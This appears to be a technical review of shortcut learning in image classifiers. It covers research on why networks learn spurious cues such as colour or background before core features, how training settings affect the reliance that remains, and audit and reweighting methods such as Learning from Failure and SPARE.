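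In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) combine the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph. The result looks like a noisy bird, which shows that people rely mostly on phase to recognise objects. Someone inspecting a dataset may therefore overlook an amplitude difference that a network picks up at once.

To find out whether networks learn amplitude or phase first, Ricci and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. When accuracy first began to improve, the network did about equally well on both sets, so it was relying on amplitude. Total intensity could not have been the cue, because they had given all the images the same overall magnitude. Later,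 as phase came to influence its predictions, the network's performance on the swapped patches got worse relative to the originals.

They also proved that phase can be very hard to learn. In their theorem, a single neuron has to distinguish pure noise from inputs with N pixels in which only the phase of one wave has been altered. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the neuron learns nothing useful from far fewer than N³ examples and needs slightly more than N³ to make real progress. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, N³ is about 17 million.

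Real networks learn edges much faster than this, apparently because the amplitudes of natural images are so uneven, with strong broad waves and weak fine ones. When Ricci and colleagues set every amplitude to one, their networks took much longer to start learning. When they gave both classes the amplitudes of one class, learning sped up again, even though amplitude no longer helped to tell the classes apart. A ResNet-18 trained on a ten-class version of ImageNet behaved the same way. The mathematical explanation of this speed-up is still a conjecture, supported by a partial derivation.

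These experiments show that a low-level property can affect learning speed without predicting the label. Strong, broad variation in that property can help a network find other features that lie in the same directions.

### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel accounts for how a network transforms its input, which the principal-component explanation leaves out. For any two images, it measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output for the other. This value would be large for two red 3s if a step on one also improved the prediction for the other. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of outputs across the dataset that training corrects independently, each at a rate set by its eigenvalue λ. With squared loss, the error along a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. For a linear model, the eigenvalues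 are the variances along the principal components, so in the two-input example they are again 4.20 and 0.045.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the kernel to study datasets in which most images fall into clusters that share a spurious feature. Its proofs assume a linear network and round, normally distributed clusters whose centres are about equally far from the origin. The result on speed also assumes infinitely wide layers. Under these assumptions, directions that point to the large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Directions that separate an aligned cluster from a nearby conflicting one have small eigenvalues, so the network learns them late.

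A further result explains why a finished network may remain biased, unlike the two-input model. When the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of a cluster has size

πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from the origin and v the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1, a cluster with 95% of the images and another with 5%. If the images in each cluster were identical, v would be 0 and both weights would be 1. With v = 0.1, they are 0.90 and 0.33. Scatter within the clusters thus gives the larger one a lasting advantage. Since photographs vary a great deal within any group, this may contribute to the low worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues found after 300 epochs on Waterbirds.

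Lim and colleagues then tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. They defined a labelling's availability as how closely it matches the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The shortcut labels had higher availability than the true ones on both datasets, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels based on which labels the network's predictions followed. The test therefore shows that the labels a network prefers are easy to learn, but it is weaker evidence that one could identify a shortcut in advance.

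They also warn that availability can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates. An audit based on learning speed may have the same weakness. If most 3s are both red and thickly drawn, and the network learns redness much faster, the 3s it learns slowly may be the ones that are not red, whatever their thickness. The audit could then miss line thickness until someone removed the colour and retrained the network.

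### A proof for a nonlinear network

Linear models can't be used to study how a network constructs a complex feature while a simple one is available. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves what happens in one such case. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule: it is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither of these numbers predicts the label by itself, much as a single pixel reveals little about shape. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share λ of examples, and the remaining numbers are random.

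They train both layers of a two-layer network with ordinary gradient descent on fresh batches of examples. Training goes through three stages:

1. In a very short opening stage, the weights that connect each hidden unit to the shortcut and to the output take on matching signs.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar percentage rate, but the initial push they receive is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, so they fall far behind.
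3. Once the network classifies the majority confidently, those examples contribute little to the gradient. The shortcut grows more slowly, and growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

As d increases, accuracy at the end of this period approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on those that contradict it. Without the shortcut, the network could have learned XOR from about the same number of examples. The third stage resembles the two-input example, in which colour removed most of the error that would have increased the shape weight.

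The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as d grows, so it doesn't cover a dataset like Waterbirds, where a fixed 5% of examples conflict. The first two stages do hold for a fixed share. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and several hidden units learned XOR around step 500. Other units kept the shortcut, so the network had learned both.

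For a simplified single unit with fixed λ, they also derived the time at which XOR overtakes the shortcut:

time ≈ ln(√γ / s) / [2λ(1 − λ)γ], with γ = ln[(1 − λ)/λ]

Here s is the XOR weight when the shortcut reaches its plateau, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If s is 0.01, the crossover comes at a time of about 18 when 5% of examples conflict and about 103 when 0.5% do. Nam and colleagues saw a change in the same direction on coloured digits, where accuracy on conflicting images was far lower when they made up a smaller share of the data. The formula leaves out interactions between units, so it indicates the trend but not the number of epochs a real network would need.

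### Preferences that change during training

In all these models, the network learns the shortcut first and the core feature later, if at all. The order can be more complicated when the data contain several groups. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) derives exact learning curves for a linear classifier trained on two clusters of examples, as the number of inputs becomes very large. The direction from one cluster's centre to the other's predicts most labels and acts as the spurious feature. The classifier aligns with this feature on a timescale of 1/[η(v + Δ)] and with the true rule on a timescale of 1/(ηΔ), where η is the learning rate, v is the squared size of the shift between the clusters and Δ is the variance within them. In one example, v is 16, Δ is 0.1 and η is 0.5, so the timescales are about 0.12 and 20. The spurious feature classifies 90% of examples correctly,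 and the classifier follows it almost completely before turning to the true rule.

If the clusters have slightly different true rules, the group on which the classifier does better can change twice. Jain and colleagues give an example in which group A has 75% of the data and a variance of 0.1, while group B has 25% and a variance of 0.5:

- At first the classifier does better on A, which is larger and has the more lopsided labels, so the spurious feature suits it.
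- It then does better on B, whose more widely scattered examples produce larger gradients.
- In the end it does better on A again, because the group's share of the data multiplied by its standard deviation is larger (0.24 against 0.18).

The theory concerns a linear classifier, but similar reversals also appeared in small nonlinear networks. One experiment used eight CIFAR-10 classes, split into a bright group and a dark group of four classes each. Each group had two classes labelled positive and two labelled negative, and the dark group made up 80% of the training data. A two-layer network did better on the bright images at first, but later did better on the dark ones.

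Brightness did not predict the label in this experiment, because the bright and dark groups each contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The network still learned the bright images sooner, probably because larger pixel values produce larger gradients. The timing of an auditor's measurement matters, because a ranking by learning speed from the first few epochs could place the bright images first even if the network is more accurate on the dark ones at the end of training.

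## When does a quickly learned cue make a classifier fail?

A network that learns a cue early may keep relying on it or may later switch to the core feature. Training accuracy doesn't show which happened, because a network that relies on the cue can also memorise the exceptions. Researchers therefore plant a cue in a dataset, train a network on that dataset, and test it on images where the cue is missing or misleading.

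### Harmful and benign spurious features

Murali and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful for a model if removing its correlation with the label would make the training task harder for that model, and benign otherwise. They mostly measure difficulty by average prediction depth, which is lower for easier tasks. In practice, a spurious feature is harmful when it is easier to learn than the core feature.

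Suppose a network must sort digits into odd and even, and every odd digit in the training set has a white patch in one corner. Detecting the patch is much easier than recognising the digit, so the patch is harmful. Now suppose each odd digit instead has a small prime number in the corner and each even digit has a composite number. To use this cue, the network would have to learn to tell primes from composites, which is harder than the original task. This cue is therefore benign, although it predicts the label as well as the patch does.

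The same feature can be harmful for one model and benign for another. If a patch is at the bottom left of even digits and the bottom right of odd ones, an ordinary fully connected network can use its position to tell them apart. A Deep Sets network processes pieces of the image separately and combines the results without regard to where they came from, so it cannot use the patch's position and has to learn the digits.

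This definition concerns how easy a feature is to learn, so a harmful feature does not always make the finished classifier fail. In the two-input example of colour and shape, colour is harmful by this definition, but the trained model uses only shape.

### Paired images and white patches

To test whether ease of learning decides the outcome, Murali and colleagues stacked two small images, one above the other. The bottom image was the core feature and the top image was the spurious one. Each came from a pair of classes, such as the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST, or aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10. For example, one class might consist of 0s above coats and the other of 1s above dresses, so either half alone predicted the label every time.

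They trained a ResNet-18 four times on each combination, then blanked out the top half of the test images. A network that had relied entirely on the top half would have to guess and would score about 50%. Average prediction depths are in brackets, and Kuzushiji-MNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters:

| Top image (spurious) | Bottom image (core) | Accuracy on the bottom image alone |
|---|---|---|
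| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.0% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 98.3% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST with a patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.8% |

In the first five rows, the network learned the easier image and the harder one made almost no difference. With both halves visible, accuracy was at least 98.9% in every row, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the failures. Nothing in the data marks one half as the core feature, so when the network used the digits and ignored the vehicles, this counted as a success only because the researchers had chosen the digits as the core.

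The last row is less clear-cut. The two images differ in depth by only 1.1 layers, versus at least 1.7 in the other rows, and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Different random starting weights led the network to different features. So when two features are about equally easy to learn, a single training run is poor evidence of whether the spurious one is harmful.

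In another experiment, they added a white patch to all ten classes of Kuzushiji-MNIST, at a different position for each class. A network trained on these images classified only about 8% of clean characters correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The same architecture reached about 98% when trained without the patches. Average prediction depth was 1.06 with the patches and 5.25 without them.

The effect was weaker in photographs where the cue had exceptions. In the selected training images, 90% of cows stood on grass and 90% of birds were on water, and the test set reversed this pattern. A ResNet-18 classified 97.2% of the training images correctly but only 59.9% of the test images. With a balanced training set, test accuracy rose to 80.2% and prediction depths shifted to later layers, so the background was harmful by the paper's definition. A classifier that used only the background would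 have got most of the test images wrong, so the network trained on biased data had evidently learned something about the animals too.

### Colour, texture and shape

The paired images show that classifiers usually rely on the easier feature, but not which features of a single object are easier. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen generated images of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to sort these images into seven classes. Two of the three features each identified the class equally well, and the third was irrelevant.

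The test of what the networks had learned was to freeze them and train a linear classifier to recover each feature from their internal activations. When colour and shape both predicted the class, the classifier could recover colour almost perfectly and shape considerably less well. In some layers of AlexNet, it recovered shape less accurately than it did from the untrained network. When shape and texture both predicted the class, shape was easier to recover than texture.

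Untrained networks gave the same ranking of colour, shape and texture. The activations in the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet contained enough information to identify colour perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest analysing an untrained network to predict, with little compute, which features it might use. This requires labels for each candidate feature, so it cannot find a cue that nobody has thought of.

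Information can be present in a network without affecting its predictions. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested the predictions directly. They trained networks on simple objects against a black background, in three classes, each with its own colour, shape, size and orientation. They then showed the networks new combinations, such as an object with the colour of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the size of class 3. The predicted class revealed which cue the network was using.

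The researchers trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, each from 10 random starting points. All three relied mainly on colour. The predictions of the fully connected network and the transformer matched each of the other cues about 33% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. The ResNet-20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When they removed colour, size took its place. An auditor who corrects one bias should therefore repeat the audit, since the network may switch to another spurious feature instead of the core one.

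Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, probably because skin colour is an easy cue. None of the three fully explained the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used a cue that the researchers had not labelled.

The preference for colour holds more generally than any preference between shape and texture. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks favoured shape over texture in their generated images, but they note that other researchers found the opposite in networks trained on ImageNet. Which feature is favoured probably depends on how distinct the shapes and textures are in the dataset.

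A network can also rely on an easy feature more than on a more reliable one. In an experiment without images, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network 32 binary inputs containing two features. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required an exclusive-or calculation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network was able to learn the hard feature, because it relied on that feature when the easy one was a poor predictor. But when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied more on the easy one.

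A network can learn one feature first but represent another most strongly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to classify an object's colour, texture and shape through separate outputs. Convolutional networks learned colour fastest and shape slowest, whether or not they had residual connections, which let information bypass a layer. Colour accounted for most of the variation in the activations of the networks without these connections, while shape accounted for most of it in the networks with them (ResNets).

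This result shows that learning speed and strength of representation can rank features in opposite orders. These networks had to learn all three features, however, so we cannot conclude that a ResNet would ignore a colour shortcut. The preference for shape is also not a fixed property of ResNets, since it reversed when Lampinen and colleagues used images with three objects and changed the questions.

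### How reliable the cue is

A cue that is right more often leaves fewer examples that reward learning anything else. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, varied this reliability by adding coloured borders to CIFAR-10 images. Each class had its own border colour, which appeared on a set percentage of its training images. They trained a small convolutional network for 200 epochs and tested it on images without borders:

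| Training images with their class's border colour | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

Raising reliability from 50% to 95% cost about 20 percentage points. The last 5% cost another 48 and reduced the network to guessing.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar drop with textures laid over CIFAR-10 images. Park, Lee and colleagues kept several pretrained networks fixed and trained only a new classifier on their outputs. They then tested it on images where the texture and the object indicated different classes. The classifier identified 56.9% of objects when the texture had matched the label at chance level in training, 44.9% when it had matched 75% of the time, and 11.4% when it had always matched. Degrading the training images did not help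 if the texture still always matched the label; accuracy was then 5.6%.

They also asked whether it matters when the cue is reliable. They trained two convolutional networks from scratch in two stages, varying the reliability of the texture in the first stage and making it highly predictive in the second. Averaged over both networks, accuracy on the objects in conflicting test images was:

| Texture reliability in the first stage | After the first stage | One epoch later | 48 epochs later |
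|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Networks that first trained with an unreliable cue had an advantage, but they lost most of it within one epoch of training on biased data. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, more of the advantage remained after one epoch. A small convolutional network that started with textures that were 25% reliable identified 63.3% of conflicting digits, compared with 12.5% for one that started with textures that were 75% reliable. The order in which a network learned features in an earlier stage of training is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave after further training on different data.

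### Learning rate and near-linear training

Training settings can also give networks trained on the same images very different biases. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports training a ResNet-18 on coloured MNIST with 2.5% conflicting examples, at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.25. Accuracy on test digits with unrelated colours ranged from 68.3% to 91.5%, and higher rates generally gave better results.

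Barsbey and colleagues trained every network until it classified all its training images correctly, including the conflicting ones. The networks trained at low learning rates had apparently memorised the conflicting images and kept using colour for the others.

The size of the effect depends on the architecture. The range was 72.7% to 76.1% for a fully connected network, but 55.7% to 86.4% for a ResNet-50. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained vision transformer ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. Changing the batch size or momentum of a ResNet-18 on coloured MNIST produced ranges almost as wide as changing the learning rate did.

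George, Lajoie and Baratin changed how far the network's internal features could develop. In George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, the output f(x) of an ordinary network is replaced with

f₀(x) + α × [f(x) − f₀(x)]

where f₀(x) is the output before training.

 

They also divide the learning rate by α². With α = 100, small changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. With α = 1, training is ordinary.

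Ordinary and near-linear training were compared on CelebA and Waterbirds at points where both networks were equally accurate on aligned images. Early on, the near-linear network was more accurate on conflicting images (those without the spurious feature), so the gap between aligned and conflicting images was larger in ordinary training. Later the runs converged, and on Waterbirds the ordinary network finished slightly ahead. In this comparison, a large early gap in learning speed did not lead to a worse classifier.

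A model that George and colleagues solved exactly suggests why the early gap differs. In near-linear training, the speed of learning along a direction in the data depends on how much the inputs vary along it, as with principal components. In ordinary training, the speed also depends on how strongly that direction correlates with the labels, so a cue that matches most labels is learned faster.

### Why a network may later abandon the cue

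Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of high learning rates to the loss on examples where the cue conflicts with the label. Early in training, the network follows the cue at any learning rate. A high learning rate then quickly increases the size of the network's outputs, which makes it more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions.

Suppose that a two-class network favours the class indicated by the cue by a margin of k. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−k)) on an aligned example and ln(1 + e^k) on a conflicting one. If 2.5% of examples conflict, their share of the total loss is:

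| Margin, k | Loss per aligned example | Loss per conflicting example | Conflicting share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 95% |

At the larger margin, a few examples that conflict with the cue account for nearly all of the loss, so training mostly pushes the weights away from relying on the cue. Across several datasets, Barsbey and colleagues found that networks did better on unbiased test images when conflicting examples had made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training. This correlation supports the explanation but does not show that the larger share caused the improvement.

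Random variation between batches may also help a network rely less on a quickly learned cue. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on two-class coloured MNIST. The networks learned colour rapidly, and the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches, which make each training step more random, reduced the final colour bias. Adding random noise to the images increased it, even though the noise did not predict the label.

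Li and colleagues model each training example as a player in a game. An example can push the weights towards a part of the network that uses the core feature or a part that uses the shortcut, and its payoff is larger when its push agrees with the average push of the batch. They prove that training on the whole dataset at once mainly improves the shortcut part in the long run, whereas training on small random batches mainly improves the core part. The proof assumes that the two parts already exist and do not interfere with each other, so it does not show how a network develops the core part.

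Truong and Truong propose weight decay as the cause, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If a solution based on the cue needs larger weights than one based on the core feature, this shrinkage should gradually move the network from one to the other. They derive a delay proportional to

ln(V₁ / V₂) / (ηλ)

where V₁ and V₂ are the sums of squared weights in the cue-based and core-based solutions, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Doubling the decay should therefore halve the delay.

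Their image experiments give this account little support. The predicted relation between decay and delay did not hold on CIFAR-10 with coloured borders. In the main comparison at 95% reliability, weak decay gave 58% to 69% accuracy on images without borders, while intermediate decay, which should have helped, gave 55% to 58%. Intermediate decay gave the best results in a smaller set of ResNet-18 runs, but it did not improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or CelebA. The argument is also inconsistent, because it assumes larger weights for the cue-based solution in one place and smaller weights in another.

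The evidence for the role of conflicting examples is stronger. Networks can learn the same cue first and still differ greatly in how much they rely on it at the end of training, depending on the learning rate, the batch size and sometimes the random starting weights. If an audit finds that a network learns a cue early, that is a good reason to test the trained network on images without the cue, preferably over several training runs with the settings the developers intend to use.

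### Cues without exceptions

If a cue is right for every training image, the network never makes the confident mistakes that could turn it away from the cue. The two-input example shows the result. When colour matches every label instead of 95% of them, the equations become

dC/dt = 4 × (1 − C − S)

dS/dt = 0.25 × (1 − C − S)

Colour's contribution C now always grows 16 times as fast as shape's contribution S. Both stop growing when they add up to 1, with C at about 0.94 and S at about 0.06. On a new image where the cues conflict, the strength of the correct answer is S − C, or −0.88, so the model gets it wrong however long training continues. With 95% reliability, the same model eventually got such images right.

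Comparing fast and slow images also can't reveal a perfect cue, because both groups have it. If every 3 in the training set is red, the slow 3s may be badly written or unusually thin, but they are red too. The same is true of the white patches on the Japanese characters, since every training image had its patch in the expected place.

The learning speed or prediction depth of the whole dataset may still look suspicious. Murali and colleagues argue that very low prediction depths should raise concern when a task is known to be difficult, and they apply this idea to chest X-rays. A depth of 1.06 is surprisingly low for recognising ten kinds of handwritten character, but telling 0s from 1s also has a low average depth, 2.2, because the task is easy. The auditor therefore needs to know roughly how hard the task should be, or to have images from another source that lack the suspected cue.

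## How does a learning-speed audit find a suspect cue?

In a learning-speed audit, the auditor looks for properties that are common to the images of a class that the network learns quickly and missing from those it learns slowly. The auditor then changes the most suspicious property and retrains the network to see whether it learns the first group more slowly.

### The procedure

1. Train the network several times on the same images with different random seeds. Store its prediction for every image at the end of each epoch, and a few times during the first one.
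2. Average each image's learning speed over the runs and rank the images within each class. A single ranking of the whole dataset would mix the effect of a cue with differences in difficulty between classes.
3. Compare the fastest and slowest tenth of each class. A program can measure mean colour, brightness and contrast, but a person may have to judge the background.
4. Check whether a property that differs between the two groups also differs between this class and the others. If it is equally common in every class, it cannot help to predict the label by itself.
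5. Remove or equalise the property in all the training images, for example by converting them to greyscale or giving them the same mean brightness. Then retrain the network and check whether the fast images slow down.

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a network learns to tell 1,000 photographs of mugs from 1,000 of bowls. The auditor trains it five times, for 20 epochs each time, and ranks the mugs by cumulative accuracy, the share of epochs in which the network classified an image correctly.

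| Property | Fastest 100 mugs | Slowest 100 mugs | All mugs | All bowls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean brightness (0 to 255) | 184 | 118 | 170 | 126 |
| Contrast | 40 | 57 | 45 | 44 |
| Mean red value minus mean blue value | 12 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| On a wooden table | 51% | 48% | 50% | 49% |

Brightness is the main suspect because the mugs that the model learns quickly are much brighter than the ones it learns slowly, and mugs are brighter than bowls. If 800 mugs and 200 bowls have a brightness above 150, a rule that calls every such image a mug and every other image a bowl is right 80% of the time.

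Contrast also differs between the fast and slow mugs, but it is a less likely cue because mugs and bowls have nearly the same average contrast. The slow mugs may take longer to learn because harsh shadows hide their shape.

The auditor now gives every image the same mean brightness and trains five new networks. As a control, the auditor also trains five more networks on the original images. The table shows the average cumulative accuracy of the same two groups of mugs:

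| Group | First runs | New runs, original images | New runs, equal brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 100 mugs | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Slowest 100 mugs | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The control is necessary because the auditor chose these mugs for their extreme scores, which are partly due to luck. Repeating the training brings both groups slightly closer to the average even when nothing else changes. The fair comparison for the fast mugs is therefore between 0.94 and 0.71, a loss of 4.6 correct epochs out of 20. The slow mugs gain three correct epochs because their darkness no longer makes them harder to learn. If the edit had only damaged the images, both groups would probably have slowed down. The model still learns the fast mugs somewhat faster than the slow ones, so brightness does not explain the whole difference.

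The network may have learned the bright images sooner because they produce larger gradients, rather than because it used brightness as a cue. This probably happened in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Jain and colleagues. Equalising brightness can't separate the two explanations, because it would remove either effect. The auditor can instead give each image the brightness of another image chosen at random from the whole dataset, so that brightness varies as much as before but no longer predicts the class. If the network still learns the newly bright images first in both classes, brightness affects learning speed even when it doesn't predict the class.

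### Why the ranking alone names no cue

A ranking orders images by how quickly the network learned them, but doesn't identify the feature it used. The bright mugs might all come from one seller, who also photographed them from above with the handle on the right. The ranking would be the same whether the network had used the brightness, the camera angle or the handle. Comparing the mugs learned quickly with those learned slowly doesn't identify which property the network used, because the groups differ in all three. The network may also have used a property the auditor didn't measure.

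Retraining the network after changing the images' brightness can support the claim that brightness made it learn these mugs sooner, provided that the edit changes no other property. To find out whether the finished classifier still depends on brightness, the auditor must also test it on images with altered brightness.

Fazla and Hashemi tested such a change on Waterbirds by training one network on the full images and another on the birds without their backgrounds. They then compared the prediction errors for two example images. Removing the background changed the errors considerably, but two images only illustrate the effect. The experiment was unusually easy to set up because Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto backgrounds. With most photographs, the auditor would first have to separate the object from its surroundings, and a poor separation could itself affect learning speed.

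### Learning from Failure

Published methods automate parts of this procedure, usually to train a better classifier rather than to identify the cue. An early example, Learning from Failure by Nam and colleagues, trains two networks at the same time. One is deliberately biased, and the other is trained with more weight on the images that are hard for the biased network.

The biased network has the loss

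(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual cross-entropy loss, this multiplies each image's gradient by p^q. If q is 0.5, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual influence on the weights, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 32%. The network therefore learns mostly from images it already finds easy, which strengthens its early preference for the spurious feature.

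The second network uses cross-entropy, but multiplies the loss on each image x by the weight

W(x) = L_B(x) / [L_B(x) + L_D(x)]

where L_B and L_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and second networks. Take a red 3 in a dataset where most 3s are red. If L_B is 0.05 and L_D is 0.45, its weight is 0.1. A green 3 might have an L_B of 3.6 and an L_D of 0.4, which gives it a weight of 0.9.

On coloured digits with 99.5% of training images aligned, this raised accuracy on test images with unrelated colours from 35.3% to 63.4%. For hair colour in CelebA, accuracy on bias-conflicting images rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, compared with 83.4% for a method that uses the gender labels. Nam and colleagues also collected photographs of six actions in typical places, such as climbing on rock walls, and tested the networks on the same actions in other places. Average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%.

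The deliberate bias is essential. On a digit dataset where 99% of the images followed the colour cue, the second network scored 74.0% with the full method. It scored only 49.9%, about the same as ordinary training, when the biased network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy. An ordinary network also learns some of the digit shapes, so its loss is a less specific sign that an image conflicts with the colour cue.

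Learning from Failure only reweights images and does not identify a cue. Nam and colleagues suggest that people could discover unknown biases by looking at the images that are hard to learn. An auditor could inspect the images with the largest weights, but would still need to work out which cue they lack.

### SPARE

SPARE, short for "separate early and resample", sorts the images of each class into groups that a person can inspect. Yang and colleagues based it on a theory of why aligned and conflicting images separate early in training. In their model, each image is the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise. They prove that for a wide two-layer network with enough data, the features' contributions to the output in favour of class c initially grow at rates proportional to:

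- core feature: a² × n_c / n
- spurious feature: b² × (n_cs − n_os) / n

Here a and b are the magnitudes of the two features, n is the number of images, and n_c is the number in class c. Of the images with the spurious feature, n_cs are in class c and n_os are in the other class.

In the earlier example of 1,000 3s and 1,000 7s, 950 images of each digit have its usual colour, red for 3s and green for 7s, and 50 have the other colour. If colour has twice the magnitude of shape, so that a = 1 and b = 2, the contributions in favour of "3" grow at these rates:

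| Image | From shape | From colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 3 | 0.5 | 4 × (950 − 50) / 2,000 = 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Green 3 | 0.5 | 4 × (50 − 950) / 2,000 = −1.8 | −1.3 |

The outputs for red and green 3s therefore move in opposite directions. If 950 of the 7s were red as well, colour would contribute nothing, which is why step 4 of the audit compares classes. The separation also requires the colour signal to be large compared with the noise.

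Another theorem describes the end of this early phase, when the network has learned about as much as a linear model can. At that point, the network's output for aligned images depends almost entirely on the spurious feature if conflicting images are rare enough and the spurious feature varies much less, relative to its magnitude, than the core feature does.

The method has three steps:

1. Train a network for a short time, usually one or two epochs if it is pretrained.
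2. Within each class, cluster the images by the network's outputs. A measure of how clearly the clusters separate determines how many there should be.
3. Train the classifier, drawing each image with a probability proportional to (1 / size of its cluster)^λ, where λ depends on how clearly the clusters separate.

If a class splits into clusters of 950 and 50 images and λ is 1, each image in the small cluster is 19 times as likely to appear in a batch as one in the large cluster. The two clusters then contribute equally to training.

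Yang and colleagues compared SPARE with ordinary training, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, which retrains a network with extra copies of the images that an earlier network misclassified. UrbanCars, one of their datasets, has two spurious features, the background and a nearby object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | SPARE |
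|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, five classes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 78.0% | 83.1% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.9% |

The figure for Learning from Failure on coloured digits is doubtful, because Fazla and Hashemi list 77.0%, taken from published work, for digits that are also 99.5% aligned. The method may be very sensitive to its settings. SPARE's results on these benchmarks also depended on some group labels, because Yang and colleagues used a labelled validation set to choose between the first two epochs.

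They had no such labels for a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, where they found the link between green leaves and insects. They trained a network from scratch and looked at its clusters after epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. The network was classifying many frogs as insects, so they inspected the insect clusters and found one that was largely insects on green leaves. A heat map of the image regions that influenced the prediction also highlighted the leaves, both then and at the end of training.

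SPARE helped reveal a cue, but people had to recognise and name it. Yang and colleagues then labelled the backgrounds by hand and found that SPARE had identified 92.8% of the minority images. Retraining with SPARE's clusters raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%. This supports their diagnosis, but rebalancing the clusters also changes the balance of every other feature that differs between them. Removing the leaves from the images and retraining would test the diagnosis more directly.

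### Sampling by learning speed without class labels

In self-supervised learning, a network learns from images without class labels. A common approach is to make two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it differently, and train the network to represent them with similar lists of numbers. *Making Self-Supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-Speed Aware Sampling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures an image's learning speed by the similarity of its two lists. An image is fast if its lists become similar early in training.

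When a network trains without labels, an image can still conflict with the combinations of features that are common in the dataset. In a collection of portraits where most blond people are women, the network can represent most portraits well through features related to gender. It learns portraits of blond men more slowly because their combination of features is rare. The label "blond" matters only later, when someone trains a classifier on the network's output.

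To make the network learn more from slow images, Zhu and colleagues average each image's similarity over past epochs, giving recent epochs more influence. They turn the resulting speed s into a weight:

h(s) = s* − γ(s − s*), or 0 if this is negative

The threshold s* is a low percentile of all the speeds, and γ controls how strongly the method favours slow images. With s* = 0.6 and γ = 2, an image with a speed of 0.5 has a weight of 0.8, one with a speed of 0.8 has a weight of 0.2, and one with a speed of 0.95 has a weight of 0. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probability of drawing that image. The method samples uniformly for the first few epochs, then updates these probabilities as training continues.

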